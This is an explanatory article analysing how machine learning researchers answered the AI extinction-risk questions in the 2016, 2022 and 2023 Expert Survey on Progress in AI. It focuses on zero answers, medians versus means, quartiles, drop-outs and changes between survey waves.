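# Zero and near-zero answers in surveys of machine learning researchers on extinction risk from AI

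## The surveys, the questions and the figures they report

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire in which machine learning researchers estimate how soon artificial intelligence will gain various abilities and how it will affect humanity in the long run. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Four of the questions concern the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or to something about as bad.

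Answers to these questions vary widely. In the 2022 wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 25% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more. The public announcement, Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave the headline figure as "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%" and mentioned the respondents at 0% in the last sentence of the same item. The 5% is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It fell among the 27% of respondents who answered above 0% and below 10%, while nearly three-quarters answered either 0% or at least double the published figure.

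### Who answers the survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four waves. Her team recruits from the author lists of leading publication venues, which in machine learning are mostly conferences, rather than picking experts by reputation. It emails the authors whose addresses it can find.

The 2016 wave surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses from the 1,634 people contacted. The 2022 wave went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The team had randomly divided the conferences' authors between this survey and another, so only half were available. For 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI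 Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, and says that authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the published results cover only 2016, 2022 and 2023.

People with strong views on extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The team's main precaution against this was to keep the invitation vague. The 2016 emails did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the welcome page, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, described only a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". The 2023 emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress".

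The other precaution was payment, which gives people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to take part. The 2016 team offered a financial reward. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the 2022 team usually offered one too, and settled on $50 for the final round after some experimentation. In 2023 the team first ran a small trial, with about a thousand authors in a paid group and another thousand in an unpaid group. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent gift card or donation. Judging whether these measures worked requires evidence on who did not respond.

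The full questionnaire would take much longer than the survey's fifteen minutes, so the software gives each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2023, for example, only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered a certain question because the others were never shown it, rather than skipping it. Since the selection is random, the smaller group is still a fair sample of the people who took the survey, though its results are noisier.

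### The four questions

One of the four questions depends on the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions tell respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. A machine that outperforms people at most jobs does not meet this definition.

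The outcome question has appeared with the same wording in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. It begins "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". Respondents then say how good or bad the overall impact on humanity will be "in the long run", by dividing 100% among five boxes:

- extremely good, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example
- on balance good
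- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with "human extinction" as the example

The 25%, the 48% and the 5% from 2022 all describe what people wrote in the last box.

That box has an awkward label. Human extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and a respondent might have had a lasting dictatorship in mind, or mass poverty. Grace judged in 2022 that the level of badness had been ambiguous and added two questions that name extinction outright. A third followed in 2023. These are the extinction questions, and each respondent gets at most one of them:

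- The general question is "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", followed by the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The loss-of-control question has the same ending but names a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

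AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports between 655 and 1,321 answers to each question on extinction risk, and Grace and colleagues give the count for each question in their paper on the survey. About half of the respondents who reached this part of the survey got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others.

| Question | Assumes HLMI exists | Answers must sum to 100% | Time limit | Cause | Waves | Answers in 2023 |
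|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | Yes | Yes, over five boxes | None | HLMI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2,704 |
| General extinction question | No | No | None | Any AI advances | 2022, 2023 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control question | No | No | None | Failure to control AI | 2022, 2023 | 661 |
| 100-year question | No | No | 100 years | Any AI advances | 2023 | 655 |

The differences matter a good deal for someone whose answer is zero. The outcome question calls for a conditional probability, the chance of an extremely bad result given that HLMI exists. The general extinction question has no such condition, so a careful respondent has to multiply the chance of extinction given HLMI by the chance that HLMI will ever exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance that it would then end in extinction, and no danger from anything less advanced.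 They should enter 10% in the last box of the outcome question and answer 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, to the general extinction question. A researcher who is certain that HLMI is impossible, and who sees no danger in lesser systems, should answer 0% to the general question but could write almost anything in the outcome question, because it assumes that HLMI exists.

Because the five boxes must total 100, a respondent can enter zero in the last one without having considered extinction. Someone who thinks mainly about the likely outcomes might write 40, 40 and 20 in the first three boxes, which leaves nothing for the other two. To enter a chance of one in ten thousand, the same person would have to write 0.01 in the last box and subtract 0.01 from another. The outcome question was also the only one in the 2023 survey that respondents could not skip, so people with no opinion had to enter numbers anyway.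 An extinction question has a single blank, which respondents could leave empty.

The 100-year question is limited by time and the loss-of-control question by cause, so answering 0% to either doesn't rule out extinction from AI altogether. A researcher who expects a catastrophe in three hundred years, and none before, can consistently answer 0% to the 100-year question. One who fears that governments will misuse perfectly obedient machines can answer 0% to the loss-of-control question. The general question covers both cases, so anyone who answers 0% to it must, to be consistent, answer 0% to the other two extinction questions. This applies only to individuals, and the surveys gave the different versions to different people. The loss-of-control question describes a narrower event than the general one, but its median answer was higher in 2022 and 2023.

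All three extinction questions also cover outcomes other than extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts explains that it added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive in them. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a 10% answer stands for everyone dying and how much for people surviving without any control over their future. The *FAQ* acknowledges this and adds that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction when they had the chance to comment. A person who answers 0% has ruled out permanent disempowerment too, which is a stronger claim than ruling out extinction alone.

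### Median, mean, quartile and zero share

The statistics can be defined using five hypothetical researchers who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%, with two answers below it and two above. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, 66 divided by 5, or 13.2%. The zero share is the percentage of respondents who answered exactly 0%, here one in five, or 20%. A near-zero answer is one above 0% and below 1%, and this group has none.

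Quartiles mark the points a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ordered list. With five people they fall on the second and fourth answers, 1% and 10%. Unlike the median, they show how spread out the answers are. Grace and colleagues reported quartiles in the 2016 wave for a different question, the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The median was 10% and the quartiles were 1% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and about a quarter answered 25% or more. A quarter of respondents answered 0% to the outcome question in 2022, which puts the lower quartile at or very near zero.

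The share of zero answers depends slightly on how the team cleaned the data. Some respondents typed words or symbols in fields meant for numbers. Grace and colleagues kept these entries when the meaning seemed clear, and give the example of changing "<20" to 20. If they applied the same rule to "<1", the entry became 1 and was no longer counted among the near-zero answers. There is no sign that this happened often.

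A median of 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave, though people sometimes misread it as the share of researchers who expect extinction. In the invented group, the median is 5%, but none of the five thinks an extremely bad outcome is more likely than not, since even the most worried gives it only even odds. AI Impacts warned against this mistake in 2023 and pointed out that the misreading would be much less alarming than the actual result. In the 2022 survey, 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more.

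A subtler mistake is to call the median an average. Reporting the 2016 results for the website Inverse, Lubin wrote that researchers "on average" gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 25% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. These figures are medians, and they add up to only 80%. The means, in the same order, were 27%, 30%, 20%, 14% and 9%, which add up to 100% because each respondent's five answers had to. The median for each outcome can come from a different respondent, so the five medians need not add up to 100% or match any one researcher's forecast.

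Later writers have quoted different figures from the same wave without making this kind of mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 2023 survey for a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", leaving out the 100-year question's words about disempowerment. The median answer to that question was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reuses the general extinction question and reports both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) from the 2023 survey.

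The share of respondents at 10% or more avoids the choice between median and mean, but it needs careful wording because a great many people may have answered exactly 10%. In 2023 that share ranged from 41% to 51% across the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues describe these respondents in the body of their paper as giving a "greater than 10%" chance. The abstract has "at least a 10% chance", and so, in effect, does a chart label in the appendix. "At least" is almost certainly the correct reading.

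## Zero answers in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The 25% from 2022 is the only published share of zero answers to the outcome question. For 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators reported other parts of the distribution, mostly the high answers. Those figures still limit how large the share of zero answers could have been.

The table covers the last box of that question, the one for an extremely bad outcome.

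| Wave | Answers | Zero share | 5% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 350 | at most 50% | at least 50% | not reported | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | 559 | 25% | at least 50% | 48% | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | at most 36% | 58% | 38% | at most about 10% | 5% | 9% |

The "at most" and "at least" entries are deduced from the published figures. When the median is 5%, at least half of the answers are 5% or higher, so at most half can be zero. No tighter limit is available for 2016.

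### The outcome question

In 2022, about 140 of the 559 people who answered (about 25%) wrote 0%, almost three times as many as wrote 50% or more. The usual margin of error for this share is about 3.6 percentage points either way, so a repeat survey of similar researchers would probably have found a zero share between 21% and 29%.

AI Impacts charted the 2016 and 2022 answers with one column per respondent, ordered by the probability each gave to the worst outcome. Estimating the share of zeros from the width of their block would be risky because, according to a note with the 2022 chart, the software may have distorted column widths or dropped columns. The only 2016 figure in the accompanying text is that 3% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 50% or more.

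Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. At most 36%, or about 970 of the 2,704, could therefore have given the extremely bad outcome 0%. The true share is probably lower, because the 36% also includes anyone who ruled out the extremely good outcome but not the extremely bad one, such as a respondent who gave the five outcomes, from best to worst, 0%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%.

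The same figures show that some people gave small answers above zero. At least 64% wrote a number above zero in the last box and 57.8% wrote 5% or more, so at least 6% wrote a number between zero and 5%. These people and those who answered zero make up the 42% who answered below 5%. The share who answered zero could be 25%, as in 2022, but 15% or 35% would also fit these figures.

Most respondents who answered below 5% were optimistic about HLMI overall. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48.4% of these net optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The other 51.6% of the optimists, who gave it less than 5%, make up 35% of all respondents and about five-sixths of everyone who answered below 5%.

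The paper's chart of the 2023 answers doesn't help in counting zeros, because it shows a random 800 responses, sorted by overall optimism rather than by the last box. But Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can calculate the exact share of zeros.

There is also no published figure for the upper tail in 2023. The nearest one is that one in ten respondents put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 9% had answered 50% or more, so it might seem that the upper tail could have stayed the same size, with nearly all of the top tenth at 50% or above. The mean makes this very unlikely. Suppose that 9% did answer 50% or more in 2023, and choose all the other answers to keep the mean as low as possible:

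- 9% of people answer exactly 50%, which adds 4.5 points to the mean
- 1% answer exactly 25%, which adds 0.25
- 28% answer exactly 10%, which adds 2.8
- 20% answer exactly 5%, which adds 1
- everyone else answers 0%

The mean comes to 8.55%, less than half a point below the actual mean of 9.0%. That gap would have to account for everyone who answered 1%, 3%, 15%, 20%, 40% or 80%. Real answers are more spread out than that, so the share of people who answered 50% or more almost certainly fell between 2022 and 2023.

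### Where the probability went

The mean for the last box rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and was back at 9% in 2023. The means for the other four boxes fit less well with the idea that researchers became more worried and then calmed down.

| Outcome of HLMI | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
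| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability given to the worst outcome fell by five percentage points. Most of that probability shifted to "on balance good" and "neutral", while "on balance bad" did not fall. The two bad outcomes together received 23% of the probability in 2016, 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. Respondents in 2023 were therefore more pessimistic overall than those in 2016, though they gave the same average probability to the worst outcome.

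The medians changed too, except for extremely bad outcomes, where the median stayed at 5%. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later waves, as Grace and colleagues note. The median for "on balance bad" was 10% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. People quote the 5% figure most, but it does not reflect these changes because so many answers cluster near it.

### The extinction questions

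In 2022, 311 people answered one of the extinction questions, compared with 2,637 in 2023. The figures below come from Grace and colleagues, except the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more to each question, which come from the later journal version of their paper.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
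| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | not reported |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | at least 50% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% |

Two of the columns measure how spread out the answers were. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an answer and the mean, is larger than the mean in every row. Since nobody can answer below 0%, this happens only when many answers are low and a few are very high.

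The interquartile range is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The paper gives only this distance, but the quartiles can be inferred. For the 100-year question, the distance is 19.9 points. The lower quartile must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile lies between 19.9% and 24.9%. People asked for a probability often write 20 but rarely write numbers like 19.9 or 22.4, and an upper quartile of 20% implies a lower quartile of 0.1%. For the general question, the distance of 19 fits quartiles of 1% and 20%, and for the loss-of-control question, the distance of 29 fits 1% and 30%.

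These quartiles are inferences, but no other pair of commonly used numbers fits. They also limit the share of zero answers, because no more than a quarter of answers can be below the lower quartile. If that quartile is 1%, zero and near-zero answers together made up at most a quarter of the total. In 2023, that would be at most about 330 of the 1,321 people who got the general question and 165 of the 661 who got the loss-of-control question. The one-quarter limit also holds for both questions in 2022.

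The lower quartile on the 100-year question was 0.1%, so at least a quarter of respondents, about 164 people, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century at 0.1% or less. Some of them answered 0% and others gave a nonzero figure of 0.1% or less, but the split can't be determined from the published figures. The share who answered 0% was again at most a quarter of all respondents.

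The lower quartile fell from 1% to 0.1% when the question included a time limit, but a very small difference between the two groups could have produced this drop. It need not mean that the time limit made the most sceptical quarter ten times more sceptical. If 24% of people answer below 1% and many others answer exactly 1%, the lower quartile is 1%. If 26% answer 0.1% or less, it is 0.1% or lower. Hardly anyone gives an answer in between, so a shift of two or three people in every hundred is enough to move the quartile from 1% to 0.1%.

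The medians can also exaggerate small differences. The median is 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general question, but in 2023 the shares of people who answered 10% or more were close, at 51% and 47% respectively. Grace had suggested in 2022 that the medians might differ only because different people answered the two questions and the middle of the distribution was close to the dividing line between 5% and 10%.

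The limits on the share of zero answers are tighter for these questions than the 36% for the 2023 outcome question, and the means are higher. A direct question about extinction seems to have drawn at least as much concern as an answer box that gave extinction as an example, probably because of the wording and layout. Faulty entries had almost no influence on these results, since Grace and colleagues discarded only two answers to the 2023 extinction questions, both outside the range from 0 to 100.

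### Comparing one wave with the next

The reports don't show whether zero answers have become more or less common, because they give a zero share only for 2022 and the limits for 2016 and 2023 are consistent with either change. They do give enough figures to compare high answers. The share of respondents who answered 50% or more rose from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022, and the share who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023.

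Sampling error doesn't explain either difference, so something about the respondents or the survey must have changed. With about 350 and 559 answers, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3 points in the upper tail, but the actual difference was 6. For the drop from 48% to 38%, chance could easily account for about 4.5 of the 10 points.

The team drew a separate sample for each survey, writing to researchers with papers from 2015, then 2021, then 2022, so the results can't show whether any individual moved from 0% to 10% or the other way. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so a large share of them had probably not yet entered it at the time of the 2016 survey. The upper tail could have grown because worried people entered the field, without any established researcher changing their mind.

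The 2023 wave also drew on six venues instead of two. To show that this made little difference, Grace and colleagues include a table comparing respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with the rest. The two groups' forecast dates for an even chance of HLMI were a quarter of a year apart, and their dates for most individual tasks were within half a year of each other. The widest gaps were 6.3 years for the automation of all occupations, which respondents expect much later than HLMI, and 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game. The table covers only dates, not how good or bad respondents expect the outcome to be.

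The venues would have to differ a great deal to explain the fall. If the NeurIPS and ICML authors had answered just as they did in 2022, with 48% of them at 10% or more, only about 24% of the other authors could have answered 10% or more for the whole sample to fall to 38%. Agreement on dates does not prove agreement on extinction, but such a gap would be surprising between groups that see the timing of AI so similarly. Repeating the team's comparison for the outcome question would show whether they do differ that much.

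The completion rate was also lower in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey that year, compared with 95% in 2023. In 2022, 559 people answered the outcome question and 179, nearly a quarter, did not. In 2023 only about 3% did not answer it. If people who thought the topic silly were more likely to give up in 2022, that year's results would overstate researchers' concern and its share of zeros would be too low.

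If all 179 missing people had answered 0%, the zero share in 2022 would have been 43% instead of 25%, and if none of them had, it would have been 19%. This range is much wider than the margin of error from sampling, but its ends are unlikely because people abandon surveys for many reasons, most obviously because they are busy.

By the same exercise, drop-outs could explain the whole fall from 48% to 38% in the share answering 10% or more only if no more than about 7% of them would have given such an answer, compared with nearly half of those who stayed. This is hard to believe of people who had mostly joined the survey for reasons other than its topic, though a smaller difference between the two groups could explain part of the fall. The growth of the upper tail since 2016 has the best support of all the changes in the distribution. Even if none of the 179 would have answered 50% or more,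 the 2022 share would still have been about 7%, more than double the 3% of 2016. Both surveys also went to authors from the same two conferences.

### What else differed in 2023

AI Impacts also lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 the outcome question came early, and about half of the respondents saw it after a new set of questions on eleven possible problems with AI over the next thirty years, including deepfakes, growing inequality and authoritarian control. AI Impacts mentions this order in its FAQ in response to the suspicion that the survey focuses on extinction from the start.

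Rating those problems first could have raised the answers by making people worried. It could also have lowered them by making people think of serious but survivable harms, which belong in the "on balance bad" box, leaving less probability for the last box. Since the software chose at random who saw the eleven problems, comparing the two halves of the sample would show which of these happened, if either did.

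Answers to the extinction questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, though they should have fallen too if researchers had become less worried about the worst outcomes. The mean for the general question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the loss-of-control question went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both medians stayed the same. Grace and colleagues call the results for the two years very similar.

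This stability is informative even though the 2022 groups were small. The standard deviations in the table put the change in the mean for the general question between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 4. A fall of 5 points, the size of the drop in the outcome question, is outside that range. The loss-of-control question is less informative because its margin is wide enough to include a 5-point fall. The two kinds of question therefore give different results for the change between 2022 and 2023, although a real change of opinion should have shown up in both. Much of the drop in the outcome question may come from the layout of the survey and from respondents leaving the 2022 survey before the end.

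If anything, events outside the survey point the other way. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI all came out between the 2022 wave, which closed in early August, and the 2023 wave, which ran in October. Respondents reacted strongly on timing, moving the forecast for an even chance of HLMI from 2060 to 2047, after a shift of only one year between 2016 and 2022. This need not affect answers to the outcome question, which is conditional on HLMI existing and has no deadline. But it does show that the survey could detect a large change in opinion in that period, and it detected none on the general extinction question.

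### The 2024 wave

A fourth set of answers would help show whether the 2023 layout caused the outcome question's lower results. If it did, a wave with the same layout should reproduce them, and one with a different layout might not. AI Impacts promised the 2024 results in its FAQ around October 2025, when the journal version of the 2023 paper appeared. By the start of December 2026, no distribution, median or zero share from the 2024 wave had been published.

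The few details in the FAQ concern participation, not the probabilities that people gave. The 2024 invitation went to tens of thousands of people and included a link where those who did not want to take part could quickly give a reason. Four respondents mentioned Katja Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her.

The 2023 wave is still the one that other researchers use for comparison. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question and plotted their answers beside those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. The plot has a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the small answers so that 0.1% and 1% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. A logarithmic scale has no position for 0%, so anyone who draws such a plot must either leave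 out the zero answers or change them to some small positive number.

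## Why the median and the mean differ so much

The 559 answers to the outcome question in 2022 had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. In 2023, answers to the general extinction question had the same median and a mean of 16.2%. Other journalists besides Lubin have confused the two. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave 5% as the "average estimate" of the chance of extinction, and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5% the "mean prediction", including for the 100-year question. The mean for that question was 14.4%, almost three times as high.

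The mean and the median differ because the typical answer is close to the bottom of the scale. An answer of 5% could be at most 5 points lower, but up to 95 points higher. Every point counts equally in a mean, so a single answer of 100% raises the average of twenty answers to 5% even if the other nineteen are 0%. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so if it is 5%, an answer of 100% affects it no more than an answer of 6%.

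The median and the mean also differ on other questions about AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 conference participants and highly cited AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists, defining it more loosely than the ESPAI does. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and Müller and Bostrom note that outliers could only be late. With about 160 answers, one person choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would add about 18 years to the mean. Probabilities stop at 100%, so any one respondent has limited influence on their mean. Among 559 answers, even a switch from 0% to 100% moves it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

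Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, once high-level machine intelligence existed. For the chance of this within two years, the median was 10% and the mean 19%. For the chance within thirty years, the median was 75% and the mean 62%. The mean was lower in the second case because answers could fall much further below a median of 75% than above it. Widely spread answers produce a mean well above the median when the median is near zero, whether or not the question is about extinction.

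### Twenty invented answers

The answers in this table are invented, but they roughly resemble those of 2022. Twenty researchers give the probability of an extremely bad outcome.

| Answer | People | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 15 |
| 10% | 3 | 30 |
| 20% | 2 | 40 |
| 30% | 2 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 1 | 90 |
| All | 20 | 289 |

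In this group, 25% of respondents answer 0%, 45% answer 10% or more, and 10% answer 50% or more. The shares in 2022 were 25%, 48% and 9%.

With twenty people, the median is halfway between the tenth and eleventh answers, ranked from lowest to highest. Both are 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 289 percentage points, so the mean is 289 divided by 20, or 14.45%. The two highest answers account for 140 of those points, or 48%. The eleven lowest, more than half of the answers, account for 19 points, or less than 7%.

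Measuring each answer's distance from 5% also helps explain the difference. Eight people answered below 5%, by a total of 36 percentage points, and nine answered above it, by a total of 225. The median can be 5% because the numbers of people on each side are nearly equal. The mean is well above 5% because it is the value at which the total distances above and below are equal.

The next table changes a few answers at a time. Each row starts again from the original twenty.

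| Change | Zero share | 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% | 5% | 14.45% |
| The 1s and the 2 become 0 | 40% | 45% | 5% | 14.25% |
| The 50 and the 90 become 20 | 25% | 45% | 5% | 9.45% |
| The 50 and the 90 become 20, and two of the 10s become 5 | 25% | 35% | 5% | 8.95% |
| Two of the 5s become 10 | 25% | 55% | 10% | 14.95% |
| All three 5s become 0 | 40% | 45% | 1.5% | 13.7% |

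Changing the 1s and the 2 to zeros raises the share of zeros from 25% to 40%, but the median stays the same and the mean falls by only 0.2 points. Readers can therefore learn little from the published medians and means about how many researchers answered 0%.

Lowering the two highest answers to 20% cuts the mean by 5 points and does not change the median. This is similar to the real fall in the mean, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In the real surveys, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more also fell by 10 points. The fourth row reproduces that fall by moving two people from 10% to 5%, which lowers the mean by only another half a point. Other changes could have produced the same fall in the mean, but it can drop by a third without any change in the most sceptical half of the group, most easily when a few very high answers disappear.

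### How much of the mean comes from the highest answers

In the published figures for 2022, the mean answer was 14%, and 9% of respondents answered 50% or more. Those respondents contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean, if they all answered exactly 50%, and at most 9 points, if they all answered 100%. Fewer than one respondent in ten therefore accounted for between about a third and two-thirds of the mean.

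AI Impacts' column chart of the 2022 answers shows each outcome's mean probability as an area. Each respondent has a column of equal width, divided among the five outcomes, so the worst outcome, with a mean of 14%, fills 14% of the chart. A respondent who answered 0% for that outcome adds nothing to its area. AI Impacts called the block of very high answers at one end "the new big black bar of doom" because it was much narrower in the 2016 chart, where it covered 3% of respondents.

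A larger share of high answers could account for most or all of the rise in the mean from 9% to 14% between those two waves. If six in every hundred respondents went from 5% to 50%, the mean would rise by 2.7 points. If they went from 5% to 90%, it would rise by 5.1 points. Either way, the median would stay at 5% as long as no more than half of respondents ended up above 5%.

A similar calculation, using quartiles inferred from the published ranges, gives the minimum share of the mean that came from the most worried quarter of respondents on the extinction questions. On the general question in 2023, the lowest quarter answered at most 1%, the next quarter at most 5%, and the third at most 20%. If everyone in those three quarters had given the highest answer in their range, they would have contributed 0.25 + 1.25 + 5 = 6.5 percentage points to the mean. The mean was 16.2%, so the most worried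 quarter contributed at least 9.7 points, or 60% of it. Their average answer must therefore have been about 39% or more. The minimum share was 56% for the 100-year question and 47% for the loss-of-control question.

### Separating the zeros from the other answers

Two short formulas show how zero answers affect the mean and the median. Let z be the zero share written as a fraction, so that z was 0.25 for the outcome question in 2022. The formula for the mean is:

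mean = (1 − z) × mean of the non-zero answers

People who answer 0% add nothing to the sum but are still counted when it is divided by the number of respondents, so they lower the mean. In 2022, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 14%, and 75% of respondents gave a non-zero answer. The mean of the non-zero answers was therefore 14% / 0.75, or about 18.7%.

For the median, imagine a hundred respondents in order, from the lowest answer to the highest. The 25 zeros come first. The middle of the line comes after 50 people, so 25 of the 75 people with non-zero answers are before it. The median is therefore the answer one-third of the way up the non-zero answers, their 33rd percentile. The general formula for this position is:

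position of the median among the non-zero answers = (0.5 − z) / (1 − z)

If nobody answers 0%, the median of the whole group is the 50th percentile of the nonzero answers. If 40% answer 0%, it is the 17th percentile, and if 45% do, it is the 9th. Once more than half of the group answers 0%, the median is 0% whatever the others answer. For example, if 51 people answer 0% and 49 answer 90%, the median is 0% and the mean is 44.1%.

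For 2022, the second formula places the median of 5% a third of the way up the non-zero answers, ranked from lowest to highest. These came from the researchers who saw any chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 48% of all respondents who answered 10% or more made up 64% of those with a non-zero answer, so the median non-zero answer was at least 10%. Leaving out the zeros would have at least doubled the median but raised the mean by only a third.

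The first formula also shows that a rise in 0% answers cannot by itself explain the lower mean in 2023. If the non-zero answers had kept their 2022 mean of 18.7%, 52% of respondents would have had to answer 0% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. According to the figures published by Grace and colleagues, at most 36% did. If 52% had, the median would also have been 0% instead of 5%. The people who answered above 0% must therefore have given lower numbers on average in 2023, with a mean of at most about 14%.

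The mean of the non-zero answers can be a misleading measure of concern, because it depends on whether sceptics write 0% or 1%. In the invented group it is 19.3%. If the 1s and the 2 become zeros, it rises to 23.8% because those three answers drop out of the calculation, although nobody has become more worried. Changing a 1% answer to 0% lowers the overall mean slightly instead of raising it.

### Why the median has stayed at 5%

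People asked for a probability tend to round to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50, so many of them give the same answer. The median is 5% whenever more than half of the respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer above 5%. If many respondents answer 5%, opinion can change a good deal without moving the median.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about 20% gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%, since few people choose 6% or 7%. These answers run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, and the median is well within that range. If another 420 people had answered 0%, in addition to the 2,704 respondents, the median would still have been 5%.

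To check whether drop-outs could have biased the 2023 medians, AI Impacts supposed that the 5% of people who did not finish the survey were the least worried. The true median for the outcome question would then be the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. For the extinction questions, AI Impacts supposed that another 5% of the least worried skipped the question, which moves the true median to the 45th percentile. The answer at both points is still 5%, because many respondents gave exactly that answer.

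In 2022, the pile of answers at 5% did much less to keep the median from rising than to keep it from falling. About 268 of the 559 respondents (48%) answered 10% or more. If twelve more people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median, which is the survey's most quoted figure, would have doubled to 10%. The margin of error for the 48% is about 4 percentage points either way, so another sample of the same researchers might well have given a median of 10% by chance. In the invented group, moving two people from 5% to 10% also doubles the median, but it adds only half a point to the mean.

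In 2023, the median for the loss-of-control question was just as close to changing, but it would have moved down. About 340 of the 661 respondents answered 10% or more, and the middle answer was the 331st. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

A constant median is weak evidence that opinion has remained constant. If about 20% of respondents answer 5% in every survey and few answer between 5% and 10%, the median is 5% whenever the share answering 10% or more is between 30% and 50%. The actual share fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

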